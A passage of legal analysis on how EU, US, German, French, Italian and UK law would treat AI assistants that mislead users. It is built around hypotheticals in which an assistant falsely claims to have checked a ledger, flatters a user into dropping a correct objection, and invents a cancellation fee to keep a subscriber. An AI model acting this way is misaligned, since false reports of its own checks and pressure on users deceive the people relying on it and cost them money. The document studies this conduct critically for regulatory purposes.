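A provider could argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government control of speech, protects its model's replies. Courts have not settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Even if an assistant's output is protected speech, the government may prohibit misleading commercial speech. A false statement that a paid service has checked a customer's ledger looks like a claim about the service's performance, so a free-speech objection is weak against a rule limited to such statements. The provider could respond that the statement was part of a discussion about revenue and did not advertise anything. That argument is fair for most of the conversation, but less persuasive for a sentence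 about what the product has just done.

The objection is much stronger against a rule that forbids an assistant from arguing too much. An official would have to decide which accurate facts were relevant and how many times the assistant could repeat them. The rule could also discourage the assistant from defending a correct answer against an insistent user. A rule against falsely claiming to have checked something avoids most of these problems, because the official only has to find out whether the check took place.

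### California's definition

California's consumer privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The state's regulations add that a company's intent is not decisive. On its own, the definition might seem to cover the three replies in the forecast case.

However, the definition only helps determine whether a person validly agreed to the use of personal data, and whether a business made it easy enough to exercise privacy rights. Under the statute, agreement obtained through a dark pattern is not consent. In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because refusing tracking took more steps than accepting it.

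An assistant could break this rule by talking a user out of deleting her data or stopping its sale. Suppose she asks it to stop the provider from selling her information, and it tells her three times that the sale improves her experience, until she gives up. The conversation would then be the interface for a privacy choice. California's law also covers employees' personal data, but a dispute about revenue involves no privacy choice.

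### The forecast case

None of the EU dark-pattern rules applies to the forecast case. Article 25 of the DSA covers online platforms, and the provider is not acting as one when its assistant talks to the analyst. The Digital Fairness Act would protect consumers, but the customer here is a firm.

Section 5 would offer a better argument if the same events happened in the United States, assuming the FTC treats a small firm as a consumer. Both replies would be hard to call deceptive on their own, because the table of quarterly figures is accurate and a reasonable reader would not take praise for the analyst's careful eye as a factual claim. The first reply also falsely describes the two lines as separate income, but the analyst can compare them herself. The false report about the ledger, however, is likely to mislead a reasonable person, and it concerns the product's performance, which the FTC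 ordinarily treats as material.

Unfairness would be harder to prove. A loss of €150,000 is substantial for the firm, but the FTC generally looks for injury to many customers. The provider would argue that the analyst could have opened the ledger, especially if it had told users in its terms to verify results. She could answer that the assistant had just told her there was no need. She has the better case on the last condition, since users benefit when an assistant defends correct answers but not when it claims to have made checks it never made.

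The FTC would still have to choose to pursue this complaint over others. Even if it won, it might get only an order to stop the practice, which would not pay for the abandoned office.

### An assistant that argues against cancelling

Now suppose the analyst wants to cancel her private subscription, which costs €20 a month. The app tells her to ask the assistant, which first lists features she has not tried. When she repeats her request, it praises the work they have done together and asks her to reconsider. When she insists, it says it has checked her contract and that leaving now would cost €60, although there is no such fee. She gives up and pays for five more months, a total of €100.

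Her loss is tiny compared with the firm's €150,000, but she has a good case in the EU today, and a far easier one than the firm's. She is a consumer, and keeping a subscription is a transactional decision. Under the UCPD, the invented fee is a false statement about her contract, and authorities can also treat onerous barriers to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice.

The Digital Fairness Act would strengthen the case against the assistant, because its repeated attempts to reverse the user's decision are close to an entry on the proposed blacklist. The European Commission also proposes a termination button for online subscriptions, cancellation in a few clicks and access to a human. Article 29, which Sibony and colleagues list among the outright bans, would prohibit interface designs that undermine the act's digital rules. A provider therefore could not comply by adding a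 termination button that opened another argument with the assistant.

An American subscriber could point the FTC to ROSCA as well as Section 5. ROSCA requires a simple way to stop recurring charges. Three rounds of argument and an invented fee are hard to describe that way, and the FTC could seek civil penalties. California's more specific law on automatic renewals lets a business make an offer to keep a customer who is cancelling online, but the business must display a link or button that lets her cancel at once. The first reply could therefore be lawful if it appeared beside such a button.

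Enforcers can also judge this exchange without deciding whether the user was right to leave, because the user asked to cancel and the contract continued. In the forecast case, by contrast, a regulator must first establish that €1.2 million was correct, then decide whether the assistant had grounds for its answer and whether the analyst should have checked. The free-speech objection is also weaker here, because a rule that requires a working way to cancel does not stop the provider from arguing that the user should stay.

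The provider's interest is also easier to see. It earns €20 for every month the user stays, and it probably set up the cancellation process on purpose, whereas it earned nothing extra when the analyst accepted a wrong forecast. If the app had also offered a visible cancel button in its settings, the claim about obstruction would be much weaker, but the invented fee would still be a false statement about the cost of leaving.

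## Testing against the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the most important test for an episode at work. The European Commission says in paragraph 136 of its guidelines that the ban protects any natural person, not only consumers, in many settings outside commerce. The ban can therefore cover the analyst's withdrawal of her correction. However, it requires significant harm, which consumer law does not.

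Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025), a guide from Denmark's digital agency, divides the ban into six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
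4. They do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
5. The person therefore takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
6. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

The Commission counts four conditions because it treats the distortion, the impairment and the changed decision as a single condition. Paragraph 61 of its guidelines also requires a plausible causal link between the techniques, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

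### Supplying or using the system

Almost any commercial assistant meets the condition on supply or use. According to paragraph 12 of the Commission's guidelines, a provider places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU in the course of business, even for free or through the cloud. A company that builds an assistant for its own staff puts it into service. The Commission also reads "use" broadly, including misuse that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen (paragraph 14).

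The ban therefore binds the employer as well as the provider. An employer that instructed its assistant to talk staff out of reopening finished work could break the ban, even if the provider's terms forbade such instructions. In the forecast case, the firm suffered the loss but was also the deployer, so if it complained, the authority might ask how it had configured the assistant.

In paragraph 40, the Commission says that providers should not supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards, which deployers should not bypass. A provider would therefore breach the ban by supplying such a system, and a single conversation is only evidence of how the system behaves. An authority would want to know whether the analyst's exchange was unusual or typical of how the assistant handles corrections.

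Developers may deliberately provoke manipulative behaviour in the laboratory, because the Act does not apply to research and testing before release. This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so an employer that tests an unreleased assistant on its actual forecasts should assume that the ban applies.

### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques work beyond conscious awareness. Most of the examples in paragraph 65 of the guidelines are images shown too briefly to notice or sounds masked by other sounds, and an ordinary written reply contains neither. A closer example is "misdirection", which means drawing a person's attention to some content so that she does not notice other content. The quarterly breakdown in the forecast case did draw attention away from the duplicate contract, but misdirection is a weak argument for the analyst because she had already noticed the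 duplicate and read the breakdown consciously.

Paragraph 67 describes manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or the person's situation. In paragraph 68, the Commission includes people who notice the influence but cannot control or resist it. This helps a user who gives in from exhaustion while knowing that the assistant is still arguing. Philosophers who require manipulation to be hidden would find it harder to call her case manipulation.

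Deceptive techniques are the most promising category for disputes about corrections. Under paragraph 70, they involve presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. In paragraph 72, the Commission mentions chatbots that present such information. The false report about the ledger fits this description well.

The provider's best defence is in paragraph 73, where the Commission accepts that a generative system which "incidentally" presents false information, or hallucinates, may not be using a deceptive technique. The defence is strongest if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the provider does not intend the system for sensitive contexts and it is not used in them. The Commission gives health, education and elections as examples of such contexts. It does not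 mention business finance, but its list is not exhaustive.

Whether a false report is incidental depends on when the assistant produces it. An invented clause number in a first draft is a typical hallucination. But when a user objects and the assistant falsely claims to have checked the ledger, the user tends to drop the objection. A regulator could test for a pattern by giving the assistant the same spreadsheet many times, with and without an objection, and counting the false reports in each case. If they appeared in 2% of ordinary replies but 30% of replies to objections, the provider would struggle to call them incidental.

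The Commission also observes, in paragraph 75, that manipulation and deception together can make people less likely to question what they read. In the forecast case, the assistant praised the analyst's careful eye before it reported the check. The praise alone would hardly be a prohibited technique, but it may have made the false report easier to believe.

### Whether someone must intend to manipulate

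Law firms disagree about the role of intent in Article 5(1)(a). On a strict reading, the word "purposefully" means that a provider or deployer must have chosen to manipulate. The European Commission adopts a broader reading in paragraph 69, under which the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. Its examples are a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data and one that learns them because people rate replies that use them highly.

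The ordinary meaning of "purposefully" supports the strict reading. That reading also fits paragraph 57, where the Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. One objection is that the article covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, which suggests that intent is unnecessary. But a strict reader can answer that these words concern the result, whereas "purposefully" concerns the technique. A provider might deliberately make its assistant sound certain without wanting anybody to decide badly. The ban could then apply because of the effect, and every word in the article would have a function.

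The broad reading relies on a different part of the sentence, which prohibits an AI system "that deploys" the techniques, so the grammar does not require a person to deploy them. The Act's definition of an AI system also allows for implicit objectives, and in paragraph 82 the Commission says that a system may pursue a manipulative objective of its own. Although the Danish version of the article uses *bevidst*, which means deliberate or conscious, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen says the operator need not have intended the system to use manipulative or deceptive techniques, because the system may have developed them over time.

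The broad reading makes it hard to explain what "purposefully" adds. The Commission answers that incidental manipulation does not count if the provider has taken appropriate measures to prevent significant harm. In practice, this makes the test depend on the provider's care rather than its intent.

The two readings give different results only for some providers. If a provider instructs its assistant to concede an error only after the user has objected three times, the provider has chosen the technique, so its conduct is purposeful on either reading. Another provider might train its assistant on user ratings, receive hundreds of complaints that the assistant reports checks it never ran, and change nothing. The ban could apply to that provider on the broad reading but may not on the strict one.

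The Commission's reading fits the text slightly better, and national authorities will probably start from it, but a court reviewing a fine of several million euros might prefer the strict reading. A person with a false statement in her transcript can partly avoid the dispute by arguing that the assistant used deceptive techniques, because it is unclear whether "purposefully" applies to "deceptive". The Commission omits "purposefully" when it lists deceptive techniques in paragraph 63, and accepts in paragraph 70 that the effect of deceiving is enough.

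### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion (paragraphs 127 to 133). Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the Commission describes it in demanding terms, as transparent influence that explains the AI system's objectives and functioning, provides relevant and accurate information, and helps the person evaluate that information.

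The word "relevant" in the Commission's description of persuasion matters when an assistant defends itself with large amounts of data. Accurate tables that do not concern the disputed contract do not help the analyst evaluate her objection, so they fall short of that description. They are not necessarily prohibited, because a complainant must still prove a manipulative or deceptive technique and each of the other conditions. Much of what assistants do when users correct them probably also falls short of the description without being banned.

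In paragraph 129, the Commission also says that manipulation often aims to benefit the manipulator at the individual's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. The provider in the forecast case earned nothing from the wrong total, which counts somewhat in its favour. However, the Commission says only "often", so the manipulator need not gain, and a provider may benefit indirectly if confident replies keep customers subscribed.

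Even an unusual technique may count as persuasion if the person knows about it and consents. In paragraph 130, the Commission gives the example of a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques openly and with the user's free consent. By analogy, an analyst could ask her assistant to argue against every correction so that she can test her own reasoning. She would then have little reason to object if it produced three more arguments for €1.4 million, but she would not have agreed to let it invent a ledger check.

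According to paragraph 131, practices that comply with other laws on transparency, fairness and individual rights are less likely to break the ban. This factor is of little use when the customer is a business. A provider that sells to firms may comply with consumer law only because that law does not apply to it, so its compliance is not evidence of how its assistant treats the people who use it.

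### The effect on the decision

The AI Act does not define a material distortion of behaviour, so the European Commission borrows from consumer law. In paragraph 80, it recommends drawing inspiration from the UCPD, including the principle that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. In paragraph 81, it adopts a version of the average consumer test, under which authorities should ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group that the system affects.

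For a tool that accountants and analysts use, the average individual is presumably a competent professional. This makes the condition harder to satisfy, because a professional is more likely to check the ledger herself. But the Commission allows authorities to consider a specific person where the average is difficult to apply, for example when the manipulation is highly personalised. A complainant could argue that every long exchange with an assistant is personalised, because the assistant composes each reply in answer to the user's own words. However, the Commission probably had in mind systems that exploit information about an individual.

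In paragraph 84, the Commission says that, as in consumer law, the effects need not have fully materialised if the system can produce them. This reading is doubtful because the article uses "reasonably likely" only for harm, whereas the techniques must be "causing" the person to take a decision. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen is stricter and requires proof, on a clear balance of probability, that the person would not have taken the decision without the system's influence.

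The difference matters most to an authority that wants to act against an assistant before anyone is harmed. On the Commission's view, the authority could rely on experiments showing how users typically respond, while on the Danish view it would also need to show that someone actually gave in to the assistant.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen looks at three things when it assesses whether a system has impaired a person's ability to decide:

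- how intensively the system interacted with the person;
- whether anything else influenced the person;
- how closely the impairment is connected with the techniques.

Its examples of impairment include pressing someone to decide quickly and cutting off access to other sources. In another example, a system gives a person so much wrong information, so often and in such detail, that it becomes hard to tell whether any of it is right. This is close to what Randazzo and colleagues call persuasion bombing, except that the information in the Danish example is false, so accurate but irrelevant data would not match it.

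The Danish guide describes distorted behaviour as behaviour that departs from what the person ordinarily does. This could work against employees who trust their assistants, because someone who accepts nearly everything her assistant writes would be behaving normally when she accepted a manipulative reply. It would make more sense to compare her decision with the one she would have taken if the assistant had answered honestly. That comparison also better fits the article's wording, which refers to a decision the person "would not have otherwise taken".

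### Significant harm

The ban covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Financial harm includes losses and economic instability, according to paragraph 89 of the Commission's guidelines. The Act sets no threshold for significant harm. In paragraph 92, the Commission suggests considering the context, the cumulative effects, how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

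In the household case, a private subscriber books a €2,000 holiday based on a wrong budget. The UCPD's difficulty with transactional decisions doesn't arise under the AI Act, because the Act covers behaviour generally, including booking a holiday. Whether the loss is significant depends on the person's circumstances. Most people with a salary would find losing €2,000 unpleasant but could make it up within months. The loss could be significant for someone who then missed the rent and lost her home.

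The authorities appear to disagree about whether small losses to many people can add up to a significant one. The Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that poses as a teenager, texts parents about an unpaid train fine and urges them to pay at once. The agency does not consider one parent's small loss significant, but it does consider the combined loss significant when more than 100 parents have paid, even though no individual is much worse off. The Commission also treats the number of victims as relevant, but it says in paragraph 91 that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". Taken literally, that sentence rules out the Danish agency's conclusion.

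This disagreement could decide many workplace cases, because assistants with millions of users can cause small errors on a large scale. The Danish approach suits a law that regulates products, since a defect that costs 100,000 people €50 each is a €5 million problem. But the article refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", which could mean harm that is significant for the group as a whole or for its individual members. Because the Commission prefers a narrow interpretation, a provider would have a fair chance of winning on this point.

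According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, only human beings can suffer harm in the sense of the ban, so losses to businesses and organisations do not count. The article itself uses "person" without specifying whether this includes companies. Elsewhere the Act uses "natural or legal person" when it clearly includes companies, as in the definition of a provider, and "natural persons" when it clearly excludes them, as in the ban on social scoring.

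In its discussion of harm, the Commission does not expressly exclude companies, but in paragraph 59 it says the ban's purpose is to protect individual autonomy, well-being and human dignity, none of which a company has. The Danish view is therefore probably right, and it removes much of the protection the ban seems to offer at work, because most direct losses from a bad forecast, a mispriced bid or a missed notice period fall on the employer.

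The ban can apply before any harm has occurred. In paragraph 94, the Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate measures to prevent it. Paragraph 96 excludes harm caused by outside factors that neither could foresee or control. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen warns that likely future harm is difficult to prove in practice, and expects the ban to apply only in fairly strong cases if nobody has yet been harmed.

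### Why the rule on vulnerabilities rarely helps professionals

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The European Commission notes in paragraph 113 that Article 5(1)(b) is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it does not require proof that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

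An ordinary professional seldom falls into one of the three categories. People at work are typically vulnerable because they are tired, facing a deadline, inexperienced or afraid of looking foolish in front of a manager. The Commission says in paragraph 103 that vulnerabilities outside the three categories do not count. A specific social or economic situation means something like extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic or religious minority. The situation can be temporary, such as over-indebtedness or unemployment, but paragraph 109 excludes conditions that anyone may experience, such as loneliness. This presumably also excludes a trainee's lack of confidence.

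An employee with a relevant disability could qualify, but she would also have to show that the assistant exploited it. Suppose an employee has a memory impairment and her assistant has a record of this from earlier conversations. If she points out that it has counted a contract twice and it answers that she must have forgotten signing the second one, it is making direct use of her impairment. An assistant that produces long tables she finds hard to read would not be exploiting her disability, since the Commission distinguishes exploitation from poor accessibility in paragraph 108.

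The Commission says in paragraph 125 that Article 5(1)(a) may still cover manipulative practices that take advantage of people outside the protected groups. Weaknesses such as a user's tiredness or an approaching deadline would then be part of the evidence that the assistant impaired her judgement.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act also regulates the general-purpose models on which many assistants run. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, offers these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;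 loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code's description of harmful manipulation partly fits an assistant that argues against correction. It covers persuasion and deception, especially in conversations over several turns and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. But it concerns strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The obvious examples are an election campaign that uses a model to deceive voters and an attempt to mislead a minister during a crisis.

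Everyday influence at work does not fit that description well. The analyst is not a high-stakes decision-maker in this sense, and the managing director of a 40-person firm is probably not one either. A model that defends its errors in millions of offices arguably affects a large population, but the words "strategic" and "targeting" fit poorly because nobody has selected those office workers in order to change what they believe. The argument for applying the description would be stronger if tests showed that a model systematically misled users whenever they challenged it.

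The code may still produce useful evidence. A company that tests its model for manipulation in long conversations may learn that, when users object, the model claims to have made checks it never made. If the company also sells an assistant that runs on the model, it could no longer say that it had no reason to foresee this behaviour. If another company sells the assistant, the developer's knowledge does not automatically count as the seller's, so the complainant would need to show that the seller knew of the results or should have asked for them.

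### Fines, inspections and the 2026 amendments

Providers and deployers that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €6 million would risk at most €420,000.

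Market surveillance authorities can act without a complaint. If a case has implications beyond one country, the authority must inform the European Commission and the authorities of the other member states. The Commission can then decide whether the practice is prohibited. Paragraph 54 describes this procedure as a way to keep the bans uniform. In a real case, the Commission's decision could settle whether small losses can be added together and whether company losses count, subject to review by the EU courts.

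Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections of businesses for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). According to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the agency supervises only some of the bans, namely those on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, the scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

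Telemarketing could raise concerns under several of these bans. A company might use AI to pressure elderly customers into buying, or to analyse the emotions in its employees' voices. A completed inspection also doesn't mean that the authority found a violation. The Danish inspections therefore set no precedent for how an authority would treat an assistant that talks an employee out of a correction.

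The ban on manipulative techniques remains in force after this year's changes to the AI Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, does not suspend or defer the prohibitions that already applied. The regulation also adds two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate intimate material without the consent of the people shown and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Neither is relevant to disputes about corrections.

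### The forecast case

The provider supplied the assistant and the firm used it. The false report about the ledger is the strongest candidate for a prohibited technique. Whether it counts depends on how often the assistant invented checks when users objected, and on what the provider knew about this and did to prevent it. The case does not include these facts. If the report was a rare error in a product with sensible safeguards, the provider could rely on the exception for hallucinations. Without the false report, the accurate quarterly breakdown and the compliment would not be enough to breach the ban.

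The sequence of messages suggests that the analyst changed her decision because the assistant said it had checked the ledger. She repeated her correction after the breakdown and again after the praise, and withdrew it only after that statement. Other explanations are possible, including that she was tired of the argument, but no other new fact came up between her last objection and her withdrawal.

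It is harder to say whether the assistant appreciably impaired her ability to decide. She had no deadline and could have opened the ledger. In the Danish example of the fake train fine, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen considers that a parent can still judge the message critically until the chatbot adds emotional pressure and urgency. The provider would say that the analyst could judge the assistant's claims at least as critically as that parent could before the pressure began. She could answer that the assistant gave her a wrong figure and also told her that somebody had already done the check that would have exposed the error. Her answer is persuasive, although an authority might expect a professional to check for herself.

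The ban can still apply even though the managing director was not part of the conversation, because it extends to harm to "another person". It was also foreseeable that a firm would spend money based on a revenue forecast, since firms use forecasts to plan spending. But the €150,000 belonged to the firm. If the ban covers only harm to human beings, the case fails regardless of the size of the firm's loss.

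### Changing the facts until the harm is significant

The harm condition is easier to satisfy when the loss falls on an individual. In each variation below, an employee correctly objects to an assistant's figure, then gives way after the assistant falsely reports having checked it.

| Changed facts | Who suffers the harm | Is it significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The managing director pays for the second office with €150,000 of his own savings | The managing director | Yes, if this is a large part of what he owns and he cannot earn it back |
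| The firm makes five employees redundant after losing the money | The employees | Possibly, if they lose their livelihoods and the loss caused the redundancies |
| Payroll clerks at many firms accept that overtime is already included in wages, and 5,000 workers lose €80 each | The workers | Yes on the Danish approach, doubtful on the Commission's |
| A pension adviser accepts an inflated estimate, and her client gives up his job for good | The client | Yes, if he can no longer afford to live and cannot return to work |
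| A hospital pharmacist accepts a dose that is ten times too high | The patient | Yes, if it causes serious injury |

The managing director's savings require the smallest change. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen gives almost the same example of significant harm, in which a person pays out a large share of his wealth and cannot recover it by his own efforts. The provider would reply that it could not have known the director would use private money. This is reasonable when the customer is a multinational, but owners of small firms often invest their own savings, and a provider that sells to small firms should expect it.

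The redundancies are harder to link to the forecast because the causal chain is longer. The analyst passed on a wrong forecast, the managing director spent the money, the firm ran short, and management decided to cut staff. If the firm had also lost its largest customer that year, the provider could attribute the redundancies to that outside event. A complainant would need evidence that the jobs would have survived if the forecast had been right.

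The hospital case is the strongest on technique as well as harm. The European Commission is less willing to excuse hallucinations in sensitive contexts such as health, provided that the provider intended the assistant for such use or the hospital deployed it there. If the provider of a general office assistant had excluded clinical use in its terms, the hospital would be the more likely target, because it decided to use the assistant for doses.

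Significant harm is only one of the conditions. Suppose the managing director loses his savings, but the provider had tested the assistant's replies to corrections and found false reports in one conversation in 50,000. It had also published that figure and told users to confirm any check themselves. An authority would probably treat the false report as an incidental error, despite the director's loss. If the provider had instead received 300 complaints about invented ledger checks and kept selling the assistant as a tool that "verifies every figure", the case against it would be strong on the Commission's reading. On the strict reading, the provider could still argue that it never chose to deceive anyone, and the outcome might depend on whether "purposefully" applies to deception.

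## When the customer is a business

In the forecast case, the firm lost the money, and the AI Act's ban probably does not cover a company's loss. If a provider's assistant misleads a firm's staff, the firm therefore needs another legal basis for a claim. It can look to its contract with the provider and to the statutes on how businesses treat each other, which differ widely between countries.

### EU rules for traders

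The UCPD protects only consumers, and the European Commission has kept that limit in its proposed Digital Fairness Act. A much narrower law, Directive 2006/114/EC, protects business customers against misleading advertising. Advertising is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the people it reaches, and is likely to affect their economic behaviour as a result. As under the UCPD, a court or authority can order the advertiser to stop even without proof of loss or fault.

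Under the directive, advertising means any representation a business makes to promote the supply of goods or services. A sales page claiming that an assistant verifies its figures clearly qualifies. A reply to an analyst who already uses the product is harder to fit into the definition, because the assistant is defending a forecast rather than promoting a sale. The directive also has no rule on pressure, so it would not cover an assistant that wore down a customer's staff with accurate but irrelevant tables. EU countries are allowed to give business customers more protection, and some do.

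### National laws that go further

Germany's *Act against Unfair Competition* (2010) is the clearest example. Section 4a prohibits aggressive practices towards consumers and "other market participants", which includes any business buying goods or services. It defines undue influence almost exactly as the UCPD does, so a business customer still has to show both a position of power and pressure. Sections 5 and 5a give business customers similar protection against misleading statements and omissions. The Act's blacklist of practices that are always illegal protects only consumers.

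The German wording helps a business customer in two ways. It treats conduct connected with the performance of a contract as a commercial practice, so a provider could hardly argue that replies to an existing subscriber fall outside the Act. Article 8 of the UCPD also requires the practice to impair the customer's freedom of choice about the trader's own product. Section 4a has no such wording, so the firm in the forecast case could argue that hiring a builder was itself a transactional decision. A court would probably resist this argument, because a provider would then be liable for any deal a customer made after a misleading reply.

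The main weakness is enforcement. Competitors, trade associations, consumer bodies and chambers of commerce can demand that a provider stop an unfair practice, but being a misled business customer does not give a firm that right. The Act gives damages only to competitors and consumers. The firm could take its transcript to its chamber of commerce or to a trade association with at least 75 member businesses, the minimum for bringing such a claim. A rival provider might be more eager to sue. Any of them could obtain an order against future false reports, but the firm would get no compensation. Even when a provider intentionally profits at the expense of many purchasers, the profit goes to the federal budget under the Act.

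France extends its rules on misleading practices to business customers, but not its rules on aggressive ones. A French firm could therefore complain that the assistant falsely reported a check, but not that it exhausted the analyst. Italy protects businesses against aggressive practices only if they are microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or total assets. A two-person design studio would qualify, but the 40-person firm in the forecast case would not.

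These national rules may need redrafting if the Digital Fairness Act becomes law. All three countries put them in the statutes that implement the UCPD, which the proposal would replace for consumers. A country could still protect business customers, but would probably have to do so in separate rules.

### When Section 5 treats a business as a consumer

In the United States, the FTC Act does not define "consumer". Cole (2008), in *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp*, appears to have been the first judge to decide whether the word includes businesses. NorVergence sold small businesses, religious groups and other non-profits a package of phone and internet services that depended on a "Matrix" box. The boxes cost NorVergence at most $1,300 each, but customers signed five-year rental agreements for as much as $120,000. IFC, a finance company, bought about 800 of the agreements and kept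 demanding payment after NorVergence collapsed.

IFC argued that only individuals buying household goods or services were consumers. Cole disagreed, because Congress had defined the word narrowly in other laws, such as the one on product warranties, but not in the FTC Act. Ordinary dictionaries also define a consumer as anyone who buys or uses goods or services, and the FTC had protected businesses for decades. Cole ruled at an early stage, when he had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true. He also relied on the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. A defendant could therefore reopen the question, but Cole's arguments from the wording of the Act do not depend on the doctrine.

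Business customers have more recent support in *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a case against a fuel-card company formerly called FleetCor. In January 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's victory on all five counts. Corpay had promised savings of 5 cents a gallon on one card, but customers saved an average of 0.1 cents. Between 90% and 95% of its customers were small or medium-sized businesses, and the court applied the usual tests for deception and unfairness to them. GALA's *FTC Wins Eleventh Circuit Ruling Over Hidden Fees and Deceptive Marketing*, a commentary for marketing lawyers, reads the decision as confirming that small businesses are consumers.

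Corpay argued that its customers were sophisticated enough to expect exceptions to the advertised savings. The court rejected this because the company pointed only to large customers such as Coca-Cola and FedEx, which made up at most a tenth of its business. A provider that sells only to multinationals would have a better argument. Corpay's disclaimers also failed, partly because they were tiny and contradicted the advertisements. By the same reasoning, a general warning that an assistant can make mistakes may not excuse a specific false statement that it has checked the ledger.

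The court also upheld an order on how Corpay must obtain customers' agreement to its fees. Under the order, agreement does not count if it comes solely from a practice or interface that substantially impairs "consumer autonomous decision-making or choice". American courts can therefore use the language of dark-pattern law to protect business customers, at least in a dispute about charges.

In *IFC Credit*, Cole quotes an FTC policy under which a statement of opinion can be deceptive if it misrepresents the basis for the opinion. A provider might call the assistant's defence of €1.4 million an opinion about how to classify revenue. That would not excuse the assistant's claim that it had checked the ledger, because it gave the check as the basis for its view.

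Business customers may wait a long time for money. The FTC sued FleetCor in 2019, but the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision then blocked refunds in that case, so the FTC filed a second, administrative complaint in 2021 to recover them. Manins (2026) reports in *Atlanta's Corpay to settle hidden fees lawsuit for $100M* that the company agreed to settle only in September 2026. The money will compensate customers who, according to the FTC, paid hundreds of millions of dollars in unwarranted fees. Law360's *FTC Inks $600K Redress Deal With Wash. Payment Cos* describes a smaller settlement in November 2026 with two companies accused of lying to small businesses about savings. They agreed to pay $600,000 and let clients leave their contracts. All these cases concern how a company sold or charged for a service, so they only indirectly support a complaint about a wrong forecast.

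### State laws in Massachusetts and New York

Some state laws, unlike Section 5, let a business sue for itself. Under section 11 of Massachusetts' chapter 93A, a business that loses money because of another business's unfair or deceptive practice can claim damages and legal fees. The court doubles or trebles the damages if the violation was wilful or knowing. Careless false statements can also violate the law, but the damages for them aren't multiplied.

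A claimant under section 11 faces two main obstacles. The conduct must have occurred primarily and substantially in Massachusetts, which a provider in California would dispute. A contractual limit on liability may also apply. In *Canal Electric v. Westinghouse* (1990), the state's highest court enforced such a limit against a section 11 claim that was essentially for breach of contract. In *H1 Lincoln v. South Washington Street* (2022), it refused to let a similar clause protect a defendant that had acted wilfully or knowingly.

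New York's new law lets only the state's Attorney General sue over unfair and abusive practices, as DLA Piper's *New York enacts the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2026) confirms. The original bill would have let private claimants do so too, according to Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2025). Private claimants can still sue only for deceptive practices that are "consumer-oriented", which New York courts take to mean practices with a broad effect on consumers. A business can sometimes meet that condition, but not in a dispute that concerns only its own contract. The governor signed the law on 19 December 2025, to take effect 60 days later, according to Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026).

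The Attorney General no longer has to show that a practice is consumer-oriented, so she can act for business customers. The new definition of an abusive practice also fits workplace assistants unusually well, because it includes taking advantage of a person's reasonable reliance in "selecting or using a product or service". The analyst relied on the assistant while using it, so the Attorney General would not have to connect the false report to a purchase. She would still have to show that the reliance was reasonable, and she would have to think the complaint worth pursuing.

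### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 prohibit misleading advertising to traders and make it a criminal offence. Local trading standards officers and the Competition and Markets Authority enforce them. The regulations do not cover pressure and do not give a misled business its own claim for damages.

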